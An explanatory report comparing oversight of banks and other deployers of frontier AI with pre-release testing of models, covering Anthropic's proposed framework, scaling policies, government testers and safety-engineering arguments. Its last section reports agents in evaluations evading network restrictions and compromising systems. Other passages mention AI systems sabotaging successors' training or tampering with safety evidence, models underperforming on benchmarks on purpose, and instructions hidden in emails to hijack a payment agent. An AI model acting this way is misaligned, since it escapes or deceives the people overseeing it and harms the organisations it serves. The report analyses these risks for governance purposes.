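# Oversight of the institutions that deploy frontier AI, compared with testing models before release

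## What it means to govern the deployment of AI

Governing the deployment of AI means setting and enforcing rules for the organisations that use AI systems in their work, rather than for the companies that build them. For example, a bank deploys AI when its investigators use it to look into suspicious transfers, and a hospital does so when it uses AI to summarise patient records. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats AI governance as covering both the development and deployment of AI systems, and includes use and management under deployment.

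Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and most of the attention they get goes to their development. Much of the public effort to make them safe goes into pre-release testing, the evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the developer offers it to users. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) cited a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. An essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks. He had in mind a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokerage firms.

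Deployer oversight means the rules, supervision and internal checks aimed at deployers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work and under its own authority. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the company that trains and releases the model. The definition includes internal checks because a firm with no regulator must write its own rules. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) worked at a bank that requires a human in the loop for every AI system. Another's company was rushing to write policies after nearly everyone there had already adopted AI tools.

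### From the developer to the bank

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven roles: chip makers, cloud hosts, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and end users. It sorts by role because one company can fill several. Google, for example, is a cloud host, a data supplier, a model developer and the operator of its own chatbot. Four of the roles are enough to describe how a model comes to be used in a bank.

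In this case the model is Claude, and its developer, Anthropic, decides what Claude learns in training, which requests it should refuse, and when and on what terms to release it. Anthropic also knows more than anyone downstream about what Claude can do. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts this but lists what a developer ordinarily cannot know about a customer organisation: whether it has approved the other party to a transfer, whether an account is corporate or personal, and who inside it may grant an exception.

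A cloud host, a company that rents out the computers on which the model runs, often sits between a developer and its customers. One example is Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Under the general rule in AWS's *Data protection* guide, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer does not see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. Customers decide, region by region, whether AWS retains those prompts and answers, according to its *Data retention* guide. To use certain models, however, customers must accept a setting that lets AWS keep the data and share it with the developer.

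This exception matters a good deal to banks. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* complains that regulated firms had used Bedrock instead of going straight to the developer because the developer would never see their data. The complaint is somewhat too broad, since turning the setting on does not make every model share data. But the trade-off is real, because a developer that can see how customers use its model is better placed to notice misuse, while those customers lose some confidentiality.

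The host may itself run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* guide, which leaves the customer responsible for inputs and outputs. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a host can cut off a customer immediately, much as a bank freezes an account. Knowing whom to cut off is harder, because everyday use consists of a very large number of small requests, many of them generated by software, whereas training a model takes a few long jobs from large, identifiable customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this difference as a serious obstacle to identity checks.

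The software supplier is the next link. FIS (2026), which keeps transaction and account records for thousands of financial institutions, announced in May that it was building an agent on Claude to investigate money laundering. The announcement doesn't name a cloud host, so Bedrock is only an example of that link. When a bank opens a case, the agent gathers evidence from across the bank's core systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and brings the riskiest cases to a human investigator. FIS decides which records the model can reach and how the system logs its work. It has promised that client data will stay within infrastructure it controls and that every conclusion will link back to its source.

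Two banks, BMO and Amalgamated, were to be among the first users. Each bank decides whether to adopt the agent, who reviews its findings, and what happens to customers whose accounts it flags. Anthropic's head of financial services said in the same announcement that "every decision stays with the investigator". That statement describes the design before general release, so it doesn't show how often investigators will disagree with an evidence file they did not assemble. FIS also keeps the software that governs, evaluates and audits the agent, so a bank will depend on FIS for part of the record it needs to check its own decisions.

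The arrangement is spreading quickly. FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026) reported that by October FIS was offering all US banks an anti-money-laundering agent built with Anthropic. Among its competitors, Fiserv picked OpenAI and Jack Henry picked Google, according to *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (Pape, 2026). A small bank may therefore acquire a frontier model because its software supplier chose one.

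The chain can be much shorter with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If a bank runs such a model on its own machines, no host checks its requests and the developer cannot withdraw its access. The developer therefore has to put any safeguards in place before release.

### Unsettled words

In this report, the bank is the deployer, because the decision about the customer is made under its authority, and FIS is a software supplier. Curl and Rozenshtein would call FIS a deployer, since they use "application deployers" for companies that build products on top of models, and they put the bank among the "end users". In the terms that *Beyond Training* takes from earlier research, FIS is a downstream developer, a company that modifies someone else's model or builds it into a working system. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) called countries whose businesses adapt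 existing models "deployer states", and observed that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) blurs the line between deployer and developer.

Deployer oversight is also called demand-side governance, with rules for developers as the supply side. The terms come from economics, where producers supply and buyers demand. It is unclear who first applied them to AI, and their meaning there varies. In The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Supply-Side vs Demand-Side AI Regulation*, "demand-side" refers to investment in citizens' ability to live with AI rather than supervision of institutions that deploy it, such as banks.

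People more often ask whether to regulate models or their uses. Ball (2025), writing with Ketan Ramakrishnan, set out the reasons on each side, and both concern freedom. Those who would regulate uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences and extensive technical standards, while those who would regulate models want developers to bear the burden of compliance so that everyone else can use the technology as they see fit.

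### One model, two departments

Suppose a bank gives the same frontier model to two departments. One uses it to draft internal memos. The other uses it as an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as moving money or changing files. This agent reads invoices and starts payments.

Both uses resemble what companies are already doing or planning. Barclays puts 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). Ni (2026) reported in *'Stop prompting, start delegating': Anthropic exec to banks* that Anthropic's head of banking told bankers the future is agents working autonomously alongside employees. In PYMNTS's *FIS CEO Says AI Raises the Stakes for Trust in Financial Services* (2026), Stephanie Ferris, the chief executive of FIS, said that banks must know how much money to move when agents act for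 their customers.

Now suppose a test before release finds that the model misreads one document in a thousand. A simple estimate of the harm in either department is:

expected daily loss = tasks per day × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × loss per uncaught error

In a hypothetical example, the two departments use the same model, with the same test result, but have very different expected losses. Each handles 1,000 documents a day, so each can expect one error a day. In the memo department, colleagues notice half the errors, and an unnoticed one wastes $20 of somebody's time, so the expected loss is $10 a day. In the payments department, the average payment is $40,000. If nobody checks the payments and the bank never recovers misdirected money, the expected loss is $40,000 a day. A second person who catches 19 errors in 20 reduces that to $2,000 a day.

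The test supplied only the error rate. The other three terms depend on how the bank has arranged its work, and the bank can change them without changing the model, for instance by capping the payments that the agent may start on its own. Bank examiners already reason this way when they scrutinize a model more closely because its mistakes would have worse consequences. Wang says more generally that governance should distinguish between actions that look alike to a machine but differ institutionally. The model's developer may see a change to a payment system only as a line of code, if at all, while the bank knows whether that change could stop customers being paid.

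The power to pay also came from outside the model, since the bank connected the model to its payment system. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls for governance beyond the model because tools, surrounding software and extra computing at the time of use can add capabilities like this one. The paper does not expect governance of the model itself to become redundant.

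Supporters of testing could reasonably reply that a better test would measure errors on invoices separately from errors on memos, and that the two rates might well differ. They could add that if the developer halves the error rate, expected losses halve in both departments and at every other bank with the same model and controls, whereas a payment cap protects only the bank that imposes it. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly point out that applications can inherit security flaws from the underlying model, so finding a flaw early protects many deployers at once.

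If a credit committee trusts a memo that misstates a borrower's debts, the error could cost more than a misdirected payment. The size of the possible loss depends on how people use the output, which is hard to judge from the department's name.

### Users and targets

So far the bank has been a user of AI, and it is easy to find. It holds a licence, keeps records and has directors who answer to a supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to stop doing something.

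The same bank is also a target. Criminals or a foreign intelligence service may use AI to look for flaws in its software or to impersonate its customers, and the bank supervisor cannot regulate their conduct. Curl and Rozenshtein note that legal enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within a jurisdiction, and they give foreign adversaries and anonymous wrongdoers as cases where it breaks down. An attacker using an open-weight model does not need an account that a developer or host could close. Even perfect supervision of the bank's own AI use would not prevent attempted attacks, which the bank would face even if it had never bought any AI.

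A supervisor can still require the target to defend itself, for example by repairing software quickly or keeping working backups. Such rules build resilience, the capacity of a system to resist, absorb and recover from harm, whoever caused it. They apply to the same institution as deployer oversight and may come from the same official, so the two are easy to confuse. But evidence that banks manage their own AI well doesn't show that they can withstand harm from someone else's.

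An organisation that deploys AI is often also a potential target of attack. According to Asset Servicing Times' *FIS and Anthropic extend partnership*, FIS sells banks an agent built on Claude and has also joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, where it uses the Mythos 5 model to scan its own systems. A single piece of software can also involve both roles. If an agent reads incoming email and can start payments, an outsider has a new way to attack the organisation, by hiding instructions in a message. Limiting what the agent may do therefore governs how the organisation uses AI and also helps protect it from attack.

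People who accept all this still disagree about where the main effort should go, and most take one of four views. The first is that developers should submit frontier models to testing and outside audit and hold back those that fail, a position Wang identifies with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The second is that institutions should answer to supervisors for how they use AI, because safeguards must address risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). The third is that governments and firms should strengthen whatever attackers are likely to hit, an approach Curl and Rozenshtein call "armor the sheep". The fourth is that courts and regulators should apply existing laws on negligence, discrimination and consumer protection before legislators write new ones for AI.

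## The case for testing models before release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for testing models before release in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees the safety of American aircraft. Developers would have to submit their largest models to a qualified third party for testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

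Amodei used to think a law requiring tests before release was premature. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he feared that legislators would write pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had already seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, and he says trivial items on a fixed list can take up 95% of the compliance work. The company therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Claude Mythos Preview changed his mind. According to Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

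The tests Amodei wants would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would not cover errors such as a misdirected payment or a faulty memo. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about testing and still think a bank's supervisor should deal with the bank's mistakes.

### The premises

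Amodei doesn't number his premises, but the general argument for concentrating on developers runs roughly as follows:

1. A few companies develop frontier models, while millions of people and organisations use them.
2. The developer is the first to be in a position to see that a model is dangerous.
3. Nobody can undo some of the harms that a model could help to cause.
4. The people harmed are often not customers of the developer or the deployer.
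5. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Therefore, for harms of this kind, somebody should test a model before release and have the power to stop it.

The first premise is easy to check. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), the detailed proposal that accompanied the essay, would regulate only companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. So few companies would qualify that a regulator could identify all of them.

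A little arithmetic shows why the small number matters. Suppose that *n* people use a model and that each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten million users independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of using a model to carry out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. A safeguard in the model that stops 99 attempts in 100 reduces that to about 1%, and the developer has to build it only once. Supervising banks and hospitals would do much less, since the attacker may well belong to no supervised institution. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence favours the developer's safeguard, because an attacker who finds a way around it can tell other attackers, and then it fails for all of them.

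The second premise holds for a model's raw abilities. Anthropic's staff could study Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any customer had the model. Some dangers may also arise before a model leaves the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses the possibility that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company could sabotage the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence about their own safety. At that stage there is no outside deployer to supervise. But the developer sees much less of what happens after release, and how far its tests can predict a model's behaviour then is a separate question.

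Biological risks are the main support for the third premise. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome is much worse. A bank can refund a customer and restore a database from a backup. The payment cap and second reviewer in the earlier bank example work because someone can step in between the error and the loss, but once a pathogen is released there may be no time to do that.

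The fourth premise is that developers lack a commercial incentive to prevent harm to people outside their contracts. A bank that loses money because of a poor model can complain, renegotiate or buy from a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the model. Someone who catches an engineered disease has no contract with the companies that developed or deployed the model. The threat of a lawsuit might supply some of the missing incentive, but the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

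The fifth premise is the strongest reason for testing models *before* release, but it applies only to some models. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw downloaded or stolen copies. This is why Anthropic wants security rules alongside the tests. Testing before release is close to the last chance to prevent harm from an open-weight model, whereas it is one of several chances for a hosted model. A national regulator can use that last chance only if it has authority over the developer. The US government has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it could not have ordered DeepSeek to hold them back.

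Unlike supporters of deployer oversight, Amodei worries more that regulators will slow progress in downstream applications of AI than that they will miss important risks. His main example is medicine, where drug approval typically takes seven or eight years and a large number of AI-designed candidates could overwhelm the agencies. This concern about licensing new drugs doesn't easily apply to a supervisor asking how a bank checks its payment agent. Amodei also supports oversight of some deployers, since he wants courts and legislatures to have authority over autonomous weapons.

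### How a threshold triggers safeguards

Anthropic had a voluntary version of this system long before it asked for a law. In September 2023 it published its first scaling policy, a public statement of the safeguards it would have in place when its models reached certain abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, policies of this type later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

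The process begins with a description of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Staff then test how close a model comes to the threshold. Since October 2024, they have had to argue that a model is far enough from it, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests, because the most accurate tests kept changing.

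Stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches the threshold or staff can't rule out that it has. For the weapons threshold, these include classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Under the plans on Anthropic's (2026) policy updates page, a slower check follows, in which a cheap model scans past conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Vetted users can get exemptions for legitimate work. Outsiders can earn bounties for finding ways around the safeguards. Other measures protect the model's parameters from theft.

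It is often hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it means that in practice a threshold is less an automatic trigger than a point at which the company owes people a longer explanation.

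Anthropic changed the consequences later that month. According to GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to take alone. It argues that if one developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

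Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence of a lead in building a "highly capable" model and can't yet argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it has not matched their level of safety. A later update adds that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

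Anthropic makes the decision internally. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors' models are already dangerous.

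A sceptic can fairly take the third version as evidence that a developer will loosen its promises when they become burdensome. Supporters of testing can reply that this is why the duty should be legally binding on every developer, and Anthropic's own policy says that having outside bodies decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough would probably work best. This is a good reply, but it means that scaling policies alone cannot make the case for testing.

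### The law Anthropic proposes

The Advanced AI Framework is much more detailed than the essay. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, and a government agency might assign them at random so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

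Anthropic offers options for blocking models and admits that there is much room for debate. In its main design, an agency could act if a developer failed to produce the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

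Anthropic's design is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before an airline can carry passengers in it. Anthropic's design doesn't require equivalent approval for each model, and the evaluator reviews a report that may be several months old. An agency could still stop a dangerous developer from releasing its next model, but the first dangerous one might already be on sale.

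The proposal also depends on evaluators who are in short supply. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluation does not yet exist. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar complaint about a plan that OpenAI published eight days earlier. It finds that OpenAI specified preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress first passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

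### What governments test now

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The five agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and after deployment.

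When the government tests a model before release, others may not learn the results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. A hospital choosing a model therefore can't count on seeing what the government found.

President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Besides its cyber defence provisions, the order sets up early government access to models. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model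 it is building qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline to take part, the government may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the problem. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order's scheme does not cover three of Amodei's four dangers.

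Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that CAISI had no role in the order, even though it already had agreements with five developers. A commentator in the same newsletter said that AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how powerful their models are, so the government needs to be able to check for itself. This is a strong argument for public testers, regardless of Anthropic's motives.

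An official cited in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) said the White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text on 10 September. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark questions, because developers who had seen them could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. Secrecy about the terms on which companies take part is harder to justify, because outsiders who can't see those terms can't tell what a developer has agreed to when it says it cooperates with the government.

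Britain's AI Security Institute, set up after the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse. The Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph story reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. A second government's testers may catch what the first missed, but the episode suggests that their early access depends on Washington not objecting, as well as on developers being willing to share their models.

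### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained much closer access at two developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

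OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Placing assessors inside a company is better than testing a finished model from outside for a few weeks, because they can watch how the company reaches its decisions. But the comparison with bank examiners is incomplete, because bank examiners work for a supervisor that can order the bank to stop. METR has the right to publish, which may embarrass a developer into waiting, but its access depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing.

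The White House is pushing other developers in the same direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as continued self-regulation. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It remains nonbinding, but on 3 December the companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals, including the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

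### Regulating the whole company

Audits and board oversight concern a company's conduct as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the law go further and regulate the developing company itself. The rules would apply to a company because of something like its yearly spending on AI research, whatever the size of any single model. The regulator could look at how the company guards its models, uses them internally and decides what to release.

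Overseeing companies is attractive because a company's conduct can be dangerous even when no release is pending. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will stay a good guide to risk, since developers can get more from a model by using more computing power when they run it. Their approach also spares small firms, which is both an advantage and a weakness, because a small firm could one day build a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic says that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make sense.

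Anthropic's own framework already combines model testing with oversight of companies. It selects companies by revenue or spending as well as by the size of their models, and several of its duties, such as whistleblower protection and a yearly certificate of compliance, have little to do with any particular release. This kind of regulation resembles bank supervision more than aircraft certification. It differs from deployer oversight in which companies it covers.

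### Who can block a release

The developer can always decide not to release a model. In June 2026, the US government showed that it can also stop one, using a method that neither Amodei's essay nor the executive order had described.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported the essay on 10 June. Two days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department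 terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before the letter. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the disclaimer covers only the order's testing section, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. But the letter had few of the protections that Amodei wanted around a blocking power. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis. According to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities". It singled out one company and came with no published independent assessment.

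A letter of this kind would achieve less against an open-weight model, since every existing copy would go on working.

None of the testers described above has a known power to stop a release. CAISI and the British institute test by agreement, and the embedded evaluators can publish what they find. EU law imposes its own duties on developers. Among proposals in Congress, the Congressional Research Service cites a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment and a discussion draft that would provide for security testing of frontier models. Unless the US government invokes a power such as export control, an American developer still makes the final decision on whether to release a model in its home market.

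## The case for overseeing the institutions that use AI

Most supporters of deployer oversight accept the need to test frontier models before release, but they claim that overseeing the organisations that use the models matters as much. Their arguments come from accident research, the law and practice of organisations, and older dangerous industries. These arguments don't all support the same version of the claim.

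### Safety belongs to a system in use

The oldest argument comes from safety engineering. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore be unsafe even when every part of it is reliable.

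Leveson writes in her book that "Safety is a system property, not a component property", a line that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers knew they normally would. The programmers of the landing software took such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so they had the software respond by shutting down the engines. The engines shut down too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so testing either one against its own specification would not have revealed the problem.

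*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the experts treat safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. Weather models sometimes give airlines wrong forecasts, he points out, but flying stays safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a facial recognition system may identify people almost perfectly, which makes it more dangerous when someone uses it to persecute them. Dobbe concludes that no AI model can be safe in isolation and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models.

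Part of this is true by definition. If safety means the absence of accidents in use, it isn't a property of a model on its own, just as it isn't a property of a car's brakes, but carmakers still test brakes. A government can't work out from this definition how to divide its effort between models and the institutions that use them.

Cases in which a company moves a proven component to a new setting are better evidence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 by citing the subsystem's good record in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues say that testing AI models is necessary but cannot establish safety on its own.

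Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, extended the argument to deliberate misuse. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, which the attacker need not show to the model. A developer could prevent a model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Software that scans incoming mail is a better defence because it can check where the link leads. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be downstream, where attackers use a model's output.

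They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also see some use in testing, since it can warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. Anthropic's discovery of Mythos Preview's hacking ability is a good example. However, their judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws predates that model by two years.

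O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that excluding either as a rule doesn't help. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that misuse is much easier to recognise from an account's whole history than from one request. Part of their argument therefore supports closer monitoring by developers after release, since the model's host holds that history and is often the developer.

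### Who should have the last word

If safety depends on the setting, somebody in that setting has to decide what an AI system may do. Wang argues that this should be the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences. He rates the claims of developers and deployers to that authority on six criteria, given here in plainer words than his:

| Criterion | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
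| Bears the consequences of the action | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Can tell apart actions that only look alike | Moderate | Strong |
| Has rules that survive a change of model or software | Weak | Strong |
| Leaves a record that will stand up to later scrutiny | Moderate | Strong |
| Sees dangerous abilities early | Strong | Moderate |
| Avoids concentrating power in a few companies | Weak | Strong |

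One of his cases is emergency access. During an outage, a manager might tell an agent to give an outside contractor temporary access to a restricted system. A developer can train the model to be cautious about such requests, but only the company knows its own rules on exceptions. People under pressure are also likely to grant access that is hard to withdraw later.

Wang would leave the decision whether to release a dangerous model to the developer or other upstream authorities, and he accepts that they may deserve an emergency veto. Where an action raises both kinds of risk, he wants controls at both the upstream and deployer levels. He takes seriously the objection that deployers vary enormously in competence, while a developer can apply one rule everywhere. He replies that a uniform rule can set a minimum standard but can't determine whether a particular bank should make a particular transfer.

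Wang rates the deployer as the better point of oversight on five of six criteria, but that score means little because he chose the criteria, assigned the ratings by judgement and gave no weights. Someone mainly worried about engineered diseases could reasonably give more weight to seeing dangerous abilities early than to the other five criteria combined. Wang also has an interest in the result because he promotes Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a scheme that attaches a record of approvals and outcomes to each action an agent takes. Two of his criteria, rules that survive a change of software and a lasting record, describe what the scheme offers. He acknowledges that being close to it may have biased him.

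The argument about consequences has a larger gap, because deployers often don't bear the worst of them. If a hospital's AI system leads a doctor to send a sick patient home, the patient suffers first, and the hospital suffers only if somebody finds out and holds it responsible. Wang has good reasons for giving deployers authority over their own actions, but it doesn't follow that deployers will use that authority well when their mistakes harm other people. Courts or supervisors are needed to make deployers bear some of the consequences.

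### A person who can say no

An organisation can have final authority on paper even if nobody in it can stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an organisation as in control only if somebody there can notice when things go badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo its effects, and stands to lose something by doing nothing. If an action can't be reversed, that person must be able to prevent it.

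They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop the system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
2. Who outside the organisation checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

A valid answer needs a named person, a date, a number that somebody else could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An honest admission that nobody has yet used or tested the stop also counts. A bank that said "our AI committee oversees all agents" would fail on every point. To pass, it might name its head of payments as the owner of the payment agent since 1 March, report that staff challenged 212 payments last quarter and changed 31 of them, and add that an outside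 auditor watched them switch the agent off in May. (The figures are invented.)

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that each organisation keep a register of its agents. An agent stores an instruction but not the reason for it, and may keep following it after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each entry would therefore list the agent's owner, a one-line purpose, permissions no wider than that purpose requires, and a date when the agent stops unless someone renews it.

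The third question is mainly for developers, but deployers face a version of it because an agent can act faster than its reviewer can read. If one employee must approve all 1,000 payments that the bank's agent prepares in a day, she has about 29 seconds for each, even if she works eight hours without a break. The bank can name her and show that she has full authority to refuse payments, but she has very little control over them.

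Problems can also go unnoticed for much longer than they should. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A hospital with fewer specialists and less access might well take longer. However, the incident happened at a developer during evaluations, so supervising hospitals or banks would not have prevented it.

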